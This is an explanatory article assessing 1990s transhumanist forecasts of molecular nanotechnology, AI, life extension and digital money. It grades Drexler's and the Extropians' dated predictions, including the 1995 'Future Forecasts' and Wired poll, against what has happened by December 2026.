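# How well 1990s transhumanist forecasts of nanotechnology and AI held up

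## Who made these forecasts, and what were they about?

Transhumanists believe that people should use technology to exceed the biological limits of the body and mind. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, a small number of them, many in California, published dates by which they expected machines that build products molecule by molecule, computers as intelligent as people, and then a period that nobody could predict in much detail. The nanotechnology dates were wrong by a wide margin. The AI dates, mostly between 2020 and 2030, have been much closer, though several have not yet arrived.

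The statistician Cosma Shalizi shares the critics' verdict on nanotechnology, although the movement's founding book won him over when he read it around 1990. In the July 2026 update of his notebook page *Nanotechnology* (1995), he writes that molecular technology exists and keeps improving, but "has very much not developed along Drexlerian lines". He adds that even researchers whom the book inspired ended up with projects that look more like wet chemistry than tiny clockwork.

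### Three overlapping circles

The Extropians were the transhumanists around *Extropy* magazine, the Extropy Institute and their mailing list. Their name comes from "extropy", a word made up as the opposite of entropy. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) uses it to mean a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. Max More was a British philosophy student who had moved to Los Angeles. According to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), he and a friend, T.O. Morrow, published 50 copies of the magazine's first issue in the late summer of 1988. The e-mail list followed in 1991 and the first conference in 1994. The magazine reached 17 issues by 1996 and then moved to the web.

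When McClellan (1995) profiled the movement in *The Tomorrow People*, for the British newspaper *The Observer*, it had only about 360 paid-up members, and another 500 people followed the list. Nearly all were radical libertarians as well as technological optimists. The movement's later reputation owes much to who was on the list. Tabarrok (2023), in *A double feature on the extropians*, counts among the prominent members the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and all three likely candidates for the inventor of Bitcoin.

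K. Eric Drexler, an MIT-trained engineer, and his wife Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute, a more conventional body, in Palo Alto in 1986, the year Drexler published *Engines of Creation*. The historian W. Patrick McCray writes in *California Dreamin'* that its first recruits came from the space-colony movement, in which both founders had been active, and much of its money from Silicon Valley. John Walker of the design-software company Autodesk became a supporter, Mitch Kapor of Lotus was an early donor, and programmers with new stock-market fortunes gave a few thousand dollars each. Peterson told McCray that such people loved the idea that they "could do with atoms what you can do with bits".

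Foresight also reached some working scientists. About 150 people attended its first conference in October 1989. The November 1998 conference drew about 300, including more than 120 from university or government laboratories, and a Nobel laureate in physics gave the keynote. But *Moses of the Nanoworld* (MIT Technology Review, 1999) describes enthusiasts and researchers at that meeting as barely engaging with each other, and few experimenters as persuaded by Drexler's proposed machines.

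The singularity writers had no institution of their own until the end of the period. Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. Hans Moravec was a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil was an inventor turned futurist. Eliezer Yudkowsky was a teenager for most of the 1990s. He proposed a "seed AI", a modest program that could rewrite its own code to make itself steadily more intelligent. Discussions on a mailing list he ran led to the founding of the Singularity Institute.

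The same names appear in all three places. Moravec reviewed *Engines of Creation* for *Technology Review* within months of its publication (*Book Review*, 1986). Minsky wrote the book's introduction and later supervised Drexler's doctorate. The table of contents in Reboil's *Extropy*, a wiki page on the magazine, lists Moravec twice as an author. It also lists Ralph Merkle, a Xerox computer scientist who was a director of Foresight. Extropy Institute's *Support our future*, a page for one of its later online summits, mentions both Peterson and Minsky.

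McCray describes such groups as "textual communities", held together by a shared canon of books and newsletters. People who have read the same two or three books and argue on the same mailing list do not form their opinions independently, so similar dates from them are weaker evidence than similar dates from independent forecasters.

### What they expected to happen

Molecular manufacturing means building products by placing molecules exactly where a design requires them. *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2023), a later edition of Drexler's 1986 book, begins his argument for it in the first chapter by contrasting human technology with living cells. Every technology from flint axes to silicon chips handles atoms in bulk, by chipping, heating, pounding or etching. But in every cell, a molecular machine called the ribosome reads a strand of RNA and links amino acids into a protein in the order the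 strand specifies. Drexler took this as proof that programmable machines of molecular size could exist, which left the question of how engineers might build their own.

Drexler proposed to get there in stages. Biochemists would first learn to design proteins. They could not yet predict how natural protein chains fold, but he thought this was less of an obstacle than it seemed, because engineers could choose chains that fold predictably. The designed proteins would then be used to build machines from tougher materials, since proteins stop working when dried, frozen or cooked. In one of his examples, an enzyme-like device would build a diamond fibre by adding carbon atoms to a small spot, layer by layer. This method of making chemical bonds at chosen sites by mechanically positioning the reacting parts later became known as mechanosynthesis.

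The ultimate goal was the assembler, a molecular-scale machine that positions reactive molecules to build things. Whole Earth Review's *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990) describes the version in Drexler's book as no more than a few hundred atoms across, with single atoms for gear teeth. Some assemblers would be able to copy themselves, and a swarm of them could build large objects. According to the Foresight Institute's own history, Drexler and his colleagues later replaced the swarm with a desktop factory about the size of a microwave oven that would turn pure chemicals into finished goods made of diamond and sapphire. A forecast of "assemblers" from 1986 and a forecast of "nanotechnology" from the late 1990s may therefore describe different machines.

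Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly everything a human mind can do. The forecasters differed over what should count, so each forecast has to be judged by the forecaster's own definition. Uploading was a second route to a mind in a machine. It meant scanning a particular person's brain in enough detail to run a copy on a computer. An upload would have human abilities even if nobody had worked out how to program them. The Extropians took this quite seriously as a prospect for themselves, and one whom McClellan met in Los Angeles was already planning to have several bodies.

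The singularity is the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange to foresee. Vinge (1993) gave the idea its standard form in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He listed four ways to reach it: a superhuman computer, a large network that "wakes up" along with its users, a computer interface so close that its user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. A superhuman intelligence could then design a better successor, which could do the same, on ever shorter time scales. The mathematician I. J. Good had called this an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s and thought it more likely than not that the first superhuman machine would appear before 2000.

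### How the two visions leaned on each other

Drexler expected assemblers to build nanocomputers, which would be microscopic but powerful mechanical computers. Many AI forecasters believed that AI was held back by a lack of computing power. Vinge wrote that three of his four routes depended largely on better hardware, and that there was little point in expecting human-equivalent machines before computers matched the brain. Hardware extrapolation, as used here, means dating human-level AI to the year when affordable computers reach the brain's estimated computing power.

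Forecasters also expected AI to help nanotechnology. A machine that can put any atom anywhere is of little use to someone who does not know which arrangements are worth making, so Drexler devoted a chapter of his book to AI that would automate engineering design. Yudkowsky went further and, according to Goertzel, thought it best to build the smarter-than-human computer first and leave nanotechnology and the other puzzles to it. Cryonics, the freezing of the dead in hope of later revival, also depended on both technologies, with nanomachines to repair the tissue and perhaps a computer to receive the mind.

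The forecasts were more persuasive together than separately because each technology was expected to help produce the other. Someone who doubted that human engineers could design an assembler by a given year could suppose that AI would do it, and someone who doubted that computers would be powerful enough for AI could count on nanocomputers. But one of the two technologies first had to be developed without help from the other.

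Vinge's date, at least, did not depend on the loop. He based it on the steady improvement of computer hardware over the previous few decades, which manufacturers had achieved with the bulk methods that Drexler hoped to replace. AI could therefore advance on conventional silicon chips without assemblers, as it has, and this is a large part of why the two sets of forecasts could fare so differently.

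### What it takes to score a forecast

A forecast can be marked right or wrong only if it has a date. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had spent the last thirty years promising results within thirty years. This reference calls a date that moves forward with the calendar a receding date. To avoid one, Vinge gave a forecast window, which is an earliest and a latest year, and wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived "before 2005 or after 2030". A point forecast gives a single year. MIT Technology Review summarised Drexler as expecting molecular manufacturing to mature in "a few decades", which is neither a window nor a point forecast, so a generous reader can put off calling it wrong for a long time.

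A forecast also needs a resolution criterion, a stated test that decides whether the event has happened. Whether "nanotechnology by 2010" came true depends on what the word means. The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi introduced it in 1974 for precision machining to tolerances of a micrometre or less. The forecast was already true by his definition when people made it, but it was false by Drexler's. Vinge's essay has a similar weakness. He remarked that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence. He also counted close teamwork between people and computers as a way to reach the singularity, so a careless test would put the singularity in 1993.

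Foresight did once specify a clear test, though without a deadline. Its Feynman Grand Prize, set up in 1996, offers $250,000 to the first team to build both a working nanoscale robotic arm and a working nanoscale computing device with specified features. The institute's history, written about twenty years later, lists the prize as unclaimed.

Ideally, a forecast also states a probability. One common scoring rule squares the difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave 90% to an event that did not happen receives a penalty of 0.81, compared with 0.25 for one who gave it 50%. Hardly any of the 1990s forecasts state a probability, so they show what the forecasters expected but very little about how sure they were. The omission is a little odd, because *Extropy* had printed Hanson's proposal for "idea futures",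 a market in which people would bet on disputed claims, as early as its eighth issue.

A forecast with a date and a test is not yet due if its date lies ahead, however likely it now looks. It is false if the date has passed and the event hasn't happened. If the event happens after that date, the forecast was late. The number of years is worth recording, since a forecaster whose predictions always come true five years late is far more useful than one whose predictions never come true. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, a discussion of Kurzweil's forecasts from 1999, says that glasses with real-time captions and translation apps for ordinary conversation arrived years later than forecast.

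Even then, counting hits can mislead. A list padded with safe forecasts will score well even if the bold ones fail. And ten forecasts that all depend on chips getting faster are closer to one forecast than to ten, because they will mostly succeed or fail together.

Besides giving dates, these writers claimed that the technology was possible and that it would have certain effects on the world, such as abundance, the end of ageing or the end of human control. These claims need to be judged separately. The Foresight Institute makes part of this distinction itself. It says it is confident that important technologies will develop up to the limits of physical law, but that nobody can confidently predict how, when or at what cost. In his first paper on the subject, in 1981, Drexler asked readers to treat it like early theory about what computers could do, which had not tried to predict particular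 machines.

Confidence that the physics allowed a technology tended to make forecasters confident about when it would arrive. Max More told McClellan that Extropian ideas "don't require any new physics to work", which may well be true but doesn't show when they would work. A missed date also doesn't prove that an assembler is impossible. Shalizi has stopped expecting Drexler's machines but still thinks they were not a crazy thing to pursue.

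### Which records survive

Only forecasts that were preserved can be checked. *Extropy* has survived fairly well, thanks to amateurs. In *Rescuing the Extropy Magazine archives*, Deku-shrub (2017) reported piecing together most of the issues, and a reader later offered scans of all but one of the missing issues. Foresight's newsletters and its popular 1991 book also survive, as do a fair number of press interviews.

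The mailing list is less completely archived. It was private for its first five years, partly so that members could speak without their employers finding out. In August 1996 More (1996) told the list that a public archive had begun a couple of weeks earlier and that none existed for the years before. When Yudkowsky learned of the gap in 1999, he compared it to the burning of the library of Alexandria. More replied that he had practically everything since 1991 or 1992 on his own machine and believed that at least a couple of others did too. The early messages may therefore still exist, but outsiders can't check them. Many messages are available from 1996 on. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a searchable site, opened with 130,000 messages by about 2,000 authors and has since grown to 256,000 messages over twenty years.

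These gaps distort the record systematically. In 1996, More suggested that old subscribers repost the messages they thought especially valuable, and few people would choose a forecast that had already gone wrong. Later fame has a similar effect, since readers search the archive for Yudkowsky or Hanson and pass over hundreds of forgotten members. Journalists had the opposite effect. They looked for the most startling remarks, so a reader who knew the Extropians only from newspaper profiles would think them wilder than they were.

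The best protection against choosing forecasts in hindsight is to use a set that several people published together before anyone could know which would prove right. *Extropy* published such a set, "Future Forecasts", in its fifteenth issue in 1995, with contributions from Drexler, More, Szabo and four others.

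## What did the Extropians predict in 1995?

For "Future Forecasts", seven people predicted when each technology on a shared list would arrive. Gregory Benford was a physicist and science fiction writer. Stephen Bridge ran Alcor, a cryonics organisation in Arizona. Mark Miller was a programmer who had worked on Xanadu, an early hypertext project, and Nick Szabo was a computer scientist interested in contracts and money. The other three were Drexler, More and FM-2030, a futurist born Fereidoun Esfandiary. According to *The Subculture*, an online history of the movement, FM-2030 joined More and Morrow in the Extropy Institute when they founded it in 1990.

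Reboil's contents list shows that Benford, Drexler, Miller and Szabo had all written for *Extropy* before, and the same issue carried a profile of FM-2030, so the seven were far from independent of one another. But they all answered the same questions, so a later reader can compare their answers.

### Tabarrok's grading

Maxwell Tabarrok graded the Extropians' 1995 forecasts in a June 2023 post called "Grading Extropian Predictions". His *A double feature on the extropians*, which introduced the post, describes the forecasts as the seven contributors' best estimates. They included an indefinite biological lifespan and self-replicating machines that consume asteroids. According to one reader's later summary of the grading, Drexler ranked last of the seven. That reader lists four things Drexler expected by 2026, none of which has happened as of December 2026.

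| What Drexler expected by 2026 | Position in December 2026 | What had to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Complete assemblers | Nobody has built one | Reliable mechanosynthesis of complex parts |
| Revival of people in cryonic storage | Nobody has revived one | Machines that can repair tissue cell by cell |
| Uploaded minds | Nobody has uploaded one | A detailed scan of a whole brain, and a way to run it |
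| A substantial part of the economy outside the solar system | Nearly all of it is on Earth | Very cheap launches, or machines that copy themselves in space |

The last item may be a slip. Drexler was wrong either way, but he may have meant only that there would be a large economy away from Earth within 31 years, which is a much less strange forecast than a large economy among other stars.

Tabarrok graded the list in 2023, three years before those dates, so Drexler could still have been right in principle. His predictions have not come true since. His other dates for nanotechnology were no better. Bayesian Investor's *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (2022) interprets *Engines of Creation* as a forecast of assemblers within 30 years. According to Elon University's collection of old predictions, Drexler told *Wired* in 1993 to expect molecule-sized computer parts around 2015.

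Last place is hard to interpret, though, because if an event still hasn't happened, the forecaster who gave the latest date has the smallest error so far, whatever the reasoning behind it. Suppose one contributor dated uploading to 2025 because of a detailed argument about brain scanning, and another dated it to 2100 on a hunch. The second forecast now looks better, and will for some decades. A cautious forecaster can therefore rank well without having understood the technology.

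Drexler's four misses are also connected. Assemblers were supposed to make the repair machines for cryonics patients, the instruments for scanning brains and much of the equipment for settling space. Without assemblers, the rest had little chance of arriving on time. Cryonics still explicitly depends on nanotechnology. Merkle's website recommends *Cryostasis Revival*, a 700-page book by Robert Freitas, as the first comprehensive "conceptual protocol" for reviving a frozen person, and the protocol relies on medical nanorobots, which don't exist either.

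### Living longer

The Extropians cared about life extension more than almost anything else on the list because they hoped to benefit from it. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler, then about 30 himself, had considered the prospects of someone who was 30 in 1986. Ordinary medical progress up to 2030 would probably keep that person alive into the 2040s or 2050s, and by then medicine might be able to reverse ageing. Anyone under 30 could therefore look forward, "at least tentatively", to an indefinite lifespan.

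This argument only requires medicine to improve fast enough that people survive until the next improvement, even if nobody cures ageing soon. Each year a person lives uses up one year of their remaining life expectancy. If medical progress adds less than a year in that time, they still get closer to death, but more slowly; if it adds more, their remaining life expectancy grows. Advocates now call the threshold of one year added per year "longevity escape velocity".

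Drexler apparently predicted that by 2025 medical science would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. Lederer, a man who planned to have himself frozen, recalled this view in a magazine article by The Rake (2007). The account is second-hand, and Drexler may have attached conditions that Lederer left out. As reported, the prediction was wrong. *Talking to My 1980 Self About the Future* (More, 2024) puts the rise in global life expectancy since 1980 at ten years. That is roughly 0.23 years per year over 44 years, less than a quarter of the required rate. Even this overstates medicine's effect on ageing, because part of the gain comes from fewer children dying.

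Max More wrote the essay as a phone call to his 16-year-old self. The boy asks whether scientists have beaten ageing, and More, then nearly 61, tells him there has been "basically zero progress in extending maximum lifespan". The oldest person on record is still Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122.

FM-2030 put the date of his forecast in his name. He was born in 1930, expected to celebrate his hundredth birthday in 2030 and thought that by then people would have an excellent chance of living forever. The forecast isn't strictly due yet, but he died of cancer in 2000 and Alcor has stored his body since. Awkwardly, both his forecast and Drexler's worked example have the breakthrough coming just in time for the person making the forecast.

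### Freezing, copying and leaving Earth

Cryonics did grow as a practice. Thousands of people have now arranged for it, according to More, who is one of them and later ran Alcor for several years. Sign-ups show demand but not whether the procedure works, so they are a poor test of a forecast about revival. The closest relevant progress is in organ storage. In 2023, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported transplanting rat kidneys that they had kept in a glass-like frozen state for up to 100 days. A brain is a much harder case than a kidney because the person's memories would have to survive too.

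Uploading is further away than the 1995 list implied, although research on it has also advanced. In 2024 a collaboration published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has roughly 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what a simulation would need, such as how strong each connection is and how it changes with experience.

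Space was the first area to disappoint More. He writes that in the booming late 1990s "only space travel seemed to lag behind", and his younger self learns that there is no Moon base and that nobody has returned to the Moon since Apollo 17. By his figures, launching a kilogram cost about 44 times as much on the Space Shuttle as on the best rockets of 2024. Lower launch costs make a space economy easier to build, but companies mostly launch satellites that serve customers on Earth. Self-reproducing asteroid eaters would have to mine and refine materials and manufacture all their own parts without help, and nobody can yet build a machine that does this on Earth.

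### Computers and networks

The circle did much better on computers and networks. Drexler's admirers point out that in 1986 he expected a worldwide hypertext system within about a decade. The World Wide Web opened to the public in 1991. He had an advantage, since Miller and other acquaintances were trying to build such a system at Xanadu. The Web was different and simpler than theirs, but his forecast was about the technology arriving, whoever supplied it.

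More's essay suggests that people of his background underestimated progress in computing. His first computer, in 1981, had one kilobyte of memory. By 2024 his watch was vastly more powerful, over two-thirds of the world's population used the internet, and there were more mobile phones than people. The boy on the telephone complains that science fiction "missed on most of that". In More's account, AI advanced slowly for decades, then very fast. He also told the boy that AI was not very good at mathematics, which stopped being true within two years.

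Computing went differently because a slightly better chip can be sold at once, and its sales help pay for the next one. Nobody will buy an assembler or a patient revival that only partly works, so those projects needed decades of funding before they could offer customers anything. Treatments for ageing are also slow to test, because a trial of whether people live longer takes most of a lifetime. Extrapolating from computers to bodies or spacecraft assumes the same commercial feedback, which those fields mostly lack.

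### Digital money

The Extropians' best-known successes were outside the fields that made them notorious. In 1993, *Extropy* published Hal Finney's article on protecting privacy with electronic cash, according to Neural Archive's *Extropy n.2*. About half the articles in issue 15, which carried "Future Forecasts", also discussed electronic cash. *Digital Cash*, another chapter of the online history, describes the issue's cover as a mock banknote for "Fifteen Hayeks", with a portrait of the economist Friedrich Hayek, who had argued that private currencies should compete with the state's.

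In 1995 this was a subject with very little to show. May (1994), in *The Cyphernomicon*, a long guide to the cypherpunks, who wanted to protect privacy through cryptography, reported "no real systems deployed, only small experiments". The leading design was David Chaum's, and its central trick was the blind signature. The bank publishes two numbers, *e* and *n*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. The three are related so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d*, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, gives the original number back. In simplified form, a withdrawal works like this:

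1. The customer picks a serial number *m* for a coin and a random number *r*, and sends the bank *m* × *r*^*e*.
2. The bank takes a dollar from the customer's account and raises what it received to the power *d*, which gives *m*^*d* × *r*.
3. The customer divides by *r* and keeps *m*^*d*, which is the bank's signature on a serial number it has never seen.
4. A shop checks the coin by raising *m*^*d* to the power *e* to recover *m*. The bank then pays the shop, provided nobody has already spent *m*.

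The bank can stop people from spending a coin twice, but it cannot tell which customer withdrew it. The Monetary Future's *Introduction to Digital Cash* (2009) recounts that Mark Grant, in his introduction to the subject for issue 15, expected this anonymity to lead to a struggle with law enforcement and with states that wished to protect their sovereignty. May also expected legal and regulatory problems to shape any launch of digital cash.

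Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, launched it in January 2009. It replaced the bank in Chaum's system with computers around the world that keep copies of a shared ledger and agree on which payments count. Bitcoin has close ties to the Extropians. Nakamoto's paper cites b-money, a proposal by Wei Dai, and Finney received the first bitcoin payment. Dai, Finney and Szabo are the usual candidates for Nakamoto.

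Bitcoin only partly fulfils the 1995 vision. Its ledger is public, so an investigator who connects an address to a person can follow that person's payments, which Chaum's system would have prevented. Most holders also treat it as an investment and seldom buy anything with it. Grant's expectation of conflict has held up better. In 2022, for example, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hid the trail between addresses, then lifted the sanctions in 2025 after a legal challenge.

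### Contracts and bets

Szabo's "Smart Contracts" followed in issue 16. He proposed writing the terms of an agreement into software or hardware so that breaking it would be expensive or impossible. He described the vending machine as a simple ancestor of the idea, since it takes a coin and dispenses the goods without the buyer and seller having to trust each other. Programmers could do little with the idea until they had a shared system to hold the money and run the code. Ethereum, a network launched in 2015, provided one, and its users call its programs smart contracts.

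Hanson's idea futures took a similar approach. A trader buys a contract that pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract sells for 30 cents, the price implies a 30% chance of the event, and anyone who thinks the true figure is 50% can expect to profit by buying. In 1995 The Observer presented the magazine as strange and idea futures as one of its stranger schemes. By then Duane Hewitt and others had built a play-money version on the web, which Hewitt described in issue 16.

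Commercial prediction markets have since become large. Traders on Polymarket staked more than three billion dollars on the 2024 US presidential election. Hanson wanted the markets to produce an honest consensus on disputed questions, including scientific ones, but most of the money is now bet on sport and elections.

### Forecasts or projects?

The articles on digital cash, smart contracts and idea futures were closer to proposals than to predictions. They mainly explained how to build something and why it would be good to have. Several of their readers later built such systems, so the existence of these systems is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

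Choosing what to work on still takes some foresight. The cryptographers had to judge that networks would spread, that people would want to pay over them and that the mathematics would hold, and their judgement was good. Grant's point about governments was a forecast in the full sense, because he was describing how other people would react.

Having a project did not guarantee success. Nanotechnology and cryonics were projects too, with institutes, donors and some very able people behind them. The difference was what the builders needed. A few programmers with ordinary computers could write a working prediction market or a first version of Bitcoin, release it and let strangers find the faults, but nobody could test a molecular assembler that way.

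### What members said on the mailing list

The list carried plenty of warnings about forecasting. On 2 December 1996, in *PREDICTION*, Sullivan (1996) reviewed a 1961 article in which G. Harry Stine extended trend curves into the future. The curves implied that a computer might have as many circuits as the brain by 1970, that a single person would command as much energy as the sun produces by 1981, and that vehicles would reach near-infinite speed by 1982. Sullivan noted that there was still no human-level AI and that even the world chess champion was human. IBM's Deep Blue beat that champion, Garry Kasparov, five months later.

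Sullivan recommended the article especially to anyone who liked to date their predictions. But he made an exception for Stine's claim that people born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents, writing that it might prove largely accurate if nanotechnology succeeded quickly. Sullivan had seen the problem with extrapolating from trends, but his exception relied on a technology that had no trend to extrapolate from. The oldest people born after 2000 are now in their mid-twenties, so the claim can't be settled for a long time.

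Three years later Hanson remarked on the list that sceptics liked to check how far off old predictions had been, and complained that few of the people then writing about the new century in the press were decent futurists. Damien Broderick (1999), in *Re: Futurism not so hard after all?*, replied with a forecast he had published in a national Australian newspaper. He told the list he had deliberately left out singularities to avoid putting off ordinary readers. The newspaper piece therefore makes his views look more moderate than those he shared among friends.

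The members' feelings in those years are harder to recover than their writings. More remembers that in the second half of the 1990s "there was a feeling that a Singularity ...". He attributes this to strong growth, rising productivity, record share prices, the web, the genome project and the first cloned mammal. Several of these were features of an economic boom and gave little evidence about whether machines would soon think or people would stop ageing. He says that internet shares then crashed, approvals of new drugs declined and American life expectancy fell.

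By the end of 2024, More thought the 2020s might turn out something like the 1990s, with AI and rockets in place of the web. But he did not return to the old expectations. In 2025 he began a series on the singularity in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, with an essay titled "Putting Brakes on the Singularity".

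## When was molecular manufacturing supposed to arrive?

Drexler's answers in *Extropy* put the arrival of complete assemblers no later than 2026. In the early 1990s he also gave conflicting dates to a Senate subcommittee, *Wired* and Foresight's donors. His colleagues made their own estimates. Nearly all of these dates have now passed.

### What *Engines of Creation* promised

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler declined to name a year for the assembler, writing that people who try to predict when a technology will arrive and what it will cost "generally fail". His example was the space shuttle, which was clearly possible, but forecasts missed its first launch by several years and its cost by billions of dollars. Like Foresight later, he was confident only about where technology would end up. He compared its development to a race in which the finish line is predictable even if the runners'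 path and pace are not.

He also gave an example of how a correct vision can mislead people about the method of achieving it. The physicist Richard Feynman had argued in 1959 that tiny machines would one day assemble molecules to order, presumably including DNA. Biochemists learned to make DNA to order long before anyone had such machines, using shortcuts specific to its chemistry.

Readers took dates from the book anyway. In his review, Moravec understood Drexler to mean less than fifty years, and agreed with him. Bayesian Investor later read the forecast as thirty years. It failed in 2016 on Bayesian Investor's reading, while on Moravec's the deadline is 2036. Drexler's example of the 30-year-old who lives until medicine can reverse ageing fits the later date better, since it would still work if the breakthrough came in the 2040s.

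### Drexler's fifteen years

On 26 June 1992, Drexler testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore. Gore asked him what he would expect by 2010 if molecular nanotechnology got the kind of public and private support that biotechnology had received over the previous decade. Drexler answered that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave, but not how fast a research programme would progress. Then, according to Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*, he gave his usual figure: "15 years would not be surprising for major, large-scale applications."

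Drexler's answer to Gore implied that large-scale applications by about 2007 would not be surprising. This is a weak claim, since even an event with a 30% chance of happening would not be very surprising, and Gore's question had assumed generous funding. In 2002 the weekly newspaper Creative Loafing left out both qualifications and reported that Drexler had predicted large-scale applications by 2007.

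An interview from the same year explains where the number came from. When the journalist Mary Eisenhart pressed him for a time frame in *Nanotechnology*, Drexler added up a series of stages:

1. Researchers adapt an atomic force microscope, which feels a surface with a very fine tip, so that it can hold reactive molecules and put them in place. Several laboratory scientists had told him that a crude prototype would take a few months.
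2. They spend about five years improving the instrument and learning to build with it. They can then make machines with about a hundred moving parts.
3. These machines do construction work themselves, including making more machines like themselves. Several more years of development bring production up to visible quantities.
4. Another five years, with a lot of money by now, lead to advanced molecular manufacturing.

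The total was fifteen years, which leaves roughly five for the third stage. Drexler said he "wouldn't place any great confidence on that number", and he was right not to. If each of the three long stages had a 70% chance of finishing on time, independently of the others, the chance of all three doing so would be about 34%. The total also assumes that work starts immediately. By Drexler's estimate, the last stage should have ended in 2007, but it was in 2008 that a group in Munich did something like the first stage, using a microscope tip to pick up single DNA molecules and set them down in a pattern.

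His 1993 forecast in *Wired* was for computers with molecule-sized parts. Elon University's copy of the text also includes a more testable claim, that "a million modern supercomputers could fit in your pocket" by "around 2015". The fastest supercomputer of June 1993 did about 60 billion calculations a second. A million of those together would have been nearly twice as fast as the fastest supercomputer of 2015, which filled a large hall in China. The transistors in the best chips of 2015 still had gates nearly a hundred atoms long.

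In October 1994 Drexler gave a more careful answer to about 70 of Foresight's supporters. Vetter (1994), in *10/21/94 Foresight Gathering*, reported two estimates that Drexler called conservative. People relying on nanotechnology should plan on twenty years, and people worried that a competitor would get it first should plan on ten. This is sensible advice about risk, because it is safer to assume a late date for something you need and an early date for something you fear. As a forecast, it gives a window from 2004 to 2014.

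He was less guarded in the rest of the talk. According to Vetter, he asked who had children under five and said that those children would probably go through puberty and the singularity at the same time, which put the singularity in the first decade of the 21st century. When sceptics brought up the broken promises of AI and nuclear fusion, he replied that those fields still had fundamental scientific questions to answer, while nanotechnology needed only engineering.

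Merkle based his dates on trends in computer hardware. *How long?* (2008), a blog's unsigned repost of what appears to be one of his web pages, first gives "I don't know" as the scientifically correct answer. It then extends the trends in the size and cost of computer parts and concludes that "we will have to develop molecular manufacturing in the 2010 to 2020 time frame" to keep hardware improving on schedule. This is an estimate of when the industry would need the technology, and it is little help in predicting when anyone could supply it. Chipmakers kept improving their chips through that decade without molecular manufacturing, by standing transistors upright and printing them with extreme ultraviolet light.

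Drexler, Peterson and Gayle Pergamit had used similar evidence in their popular 1991 book, *Unbounding the Future*. In the chapter *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, they quoted an IBM researcher who expected the same curve to reach the atomic scale in about 2020, but they called the timetable for nanotechnology unpredictable. A later chapter, *Policy and Prospects*, nevertheless set its scenarios for the rise of nanotechnology in "perhaps, the next ten to twenty years", or 2001 to 2011.

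### The *Wired* poll of August 1995

The fullest set of dates comes from "Reality Check", a column in which *Wired* asked specialists when much-discussed technologies would arrive. For August 1995 it asked five people about nanotechnology. They were Drexler; Robert Birge, a chemist at Syracuse University who worked on molecular electronics; Donald Brenner, a materials scientist at North Carolina State University; J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who ran the main internet discussion group on nanotechnology; and Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared a Nobel Prize the following year for discovering buckyballs, hollow molecules of 60 carbon atoms.

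| | Assembler | Nanocomputer | Cell repair | First commercial product | Nanotechnology law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birge | 2005 | 2040 | 2030 | 2002 | 1998 |
| Brenner | 2025 | 2040 | 2035 | 2000 | 2036 |
| Drexler | 2015 | 2017 | 2018 | 2015 | 2015 |
| Hall | 2010 | 2010 | 2050 | 2005 | 1995 |
| Smalley | 2000 | 2100 | 2010 | 2000 | 2000 |
| Mean | 2011 | 2041 | 2029 | 2004 | 2009 |

This was a friendly panel. Birge had helped judge the first Feynman Prize, Foresight's research award (Foresight Institute, 1993), and Brenner won one in 2002. The panel also had only five people, so one answer could change the mean a lot. Without Smalley's 2100, the mean for the nanocomputer falls from 2041 to 2027.

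The bigger problem is that the five forecasters were probably not giving dates for the same things. Drexler put everything between 2015 and 2018, which fits his view that an assembler would quickly build the rest. Birge left 35 years between the assembler and the nanocomputer, and Smalley left a century. Birge, Brenner and Hall expected a commercial product before the assembler, so they can't have meant a product made by assemblers.

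*Wired*'s wording allowed this because the column described an assembler as a device that rotates and positions single molecules. *Unbounding the Future*, which Drexler co-wrote, describes a much more demanding design. In the chapter that the Foresight Institute has put online, the assembler is a computer-controlled arm packed with gears and shafts. It changes its own tools, performs about a million operations a second and can limit its errors to one in a trillion.

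Assemblers, as *Wired* described them, arrived before 2000. Physicists at Cornell University rotated a single molecule with a scanning tunnelling microscope in 1998. In 1999, other physicists there used the same kind of microscope to pick up carbon monoxide molecules and bond them to chosen iron atoms. The technologies in the other columns also count as having arrived if a reader accepts the nearest real equivalent.

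| | Nearest real thing | Drexler's sense, at December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assembler | Microscopes that rotate and bond single molecules, by 1999 | Nobody has built one; all five dates missed |
| Nanocomputer | Chips with parts smaller than 100 nanometres, by about 2003 | Nobody has built one; Hall and Drexler missed, three dates not yet due |
| Cell repair | A gene editor that corrected one error in an infant's liver cells, in 2025 | No repair machines exist; Smalley and Drexler missed, three dates not yet due |
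| First commercial product | Sunscreen containing nanoparticles, by 2000 | Nobody sells one; all five dates missed |
| Nanotechnology law | A US research act, in 2003 | No law specifically governs assemblers; four dates missed, Brenner's not yet due |

On the loose reading, 20 of the 25 events happened by the date given. Eighteen of the 25 dates have passed, and by Drexler's definition all 18 were wrong. The loose score is not very impressive, because IBM had already moved single atoms six years before the poll and some of the other events were nearly certain. Drexler clearly used his own definition, so his forecast of 2015 was wrong.

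The law column is the most doubtful. The Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 189, 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2006) records a hearing on the 2003 act, which set up and funded research programmes. Anyone who had expected Congress to restrict a dangerous technology would not have counted that act. The European rules adopted in 2009 on labelling nanomaterials in cosmetics look more like regulation, but they cover ingredients such as sunscreen particles, not molecular manufacturing.

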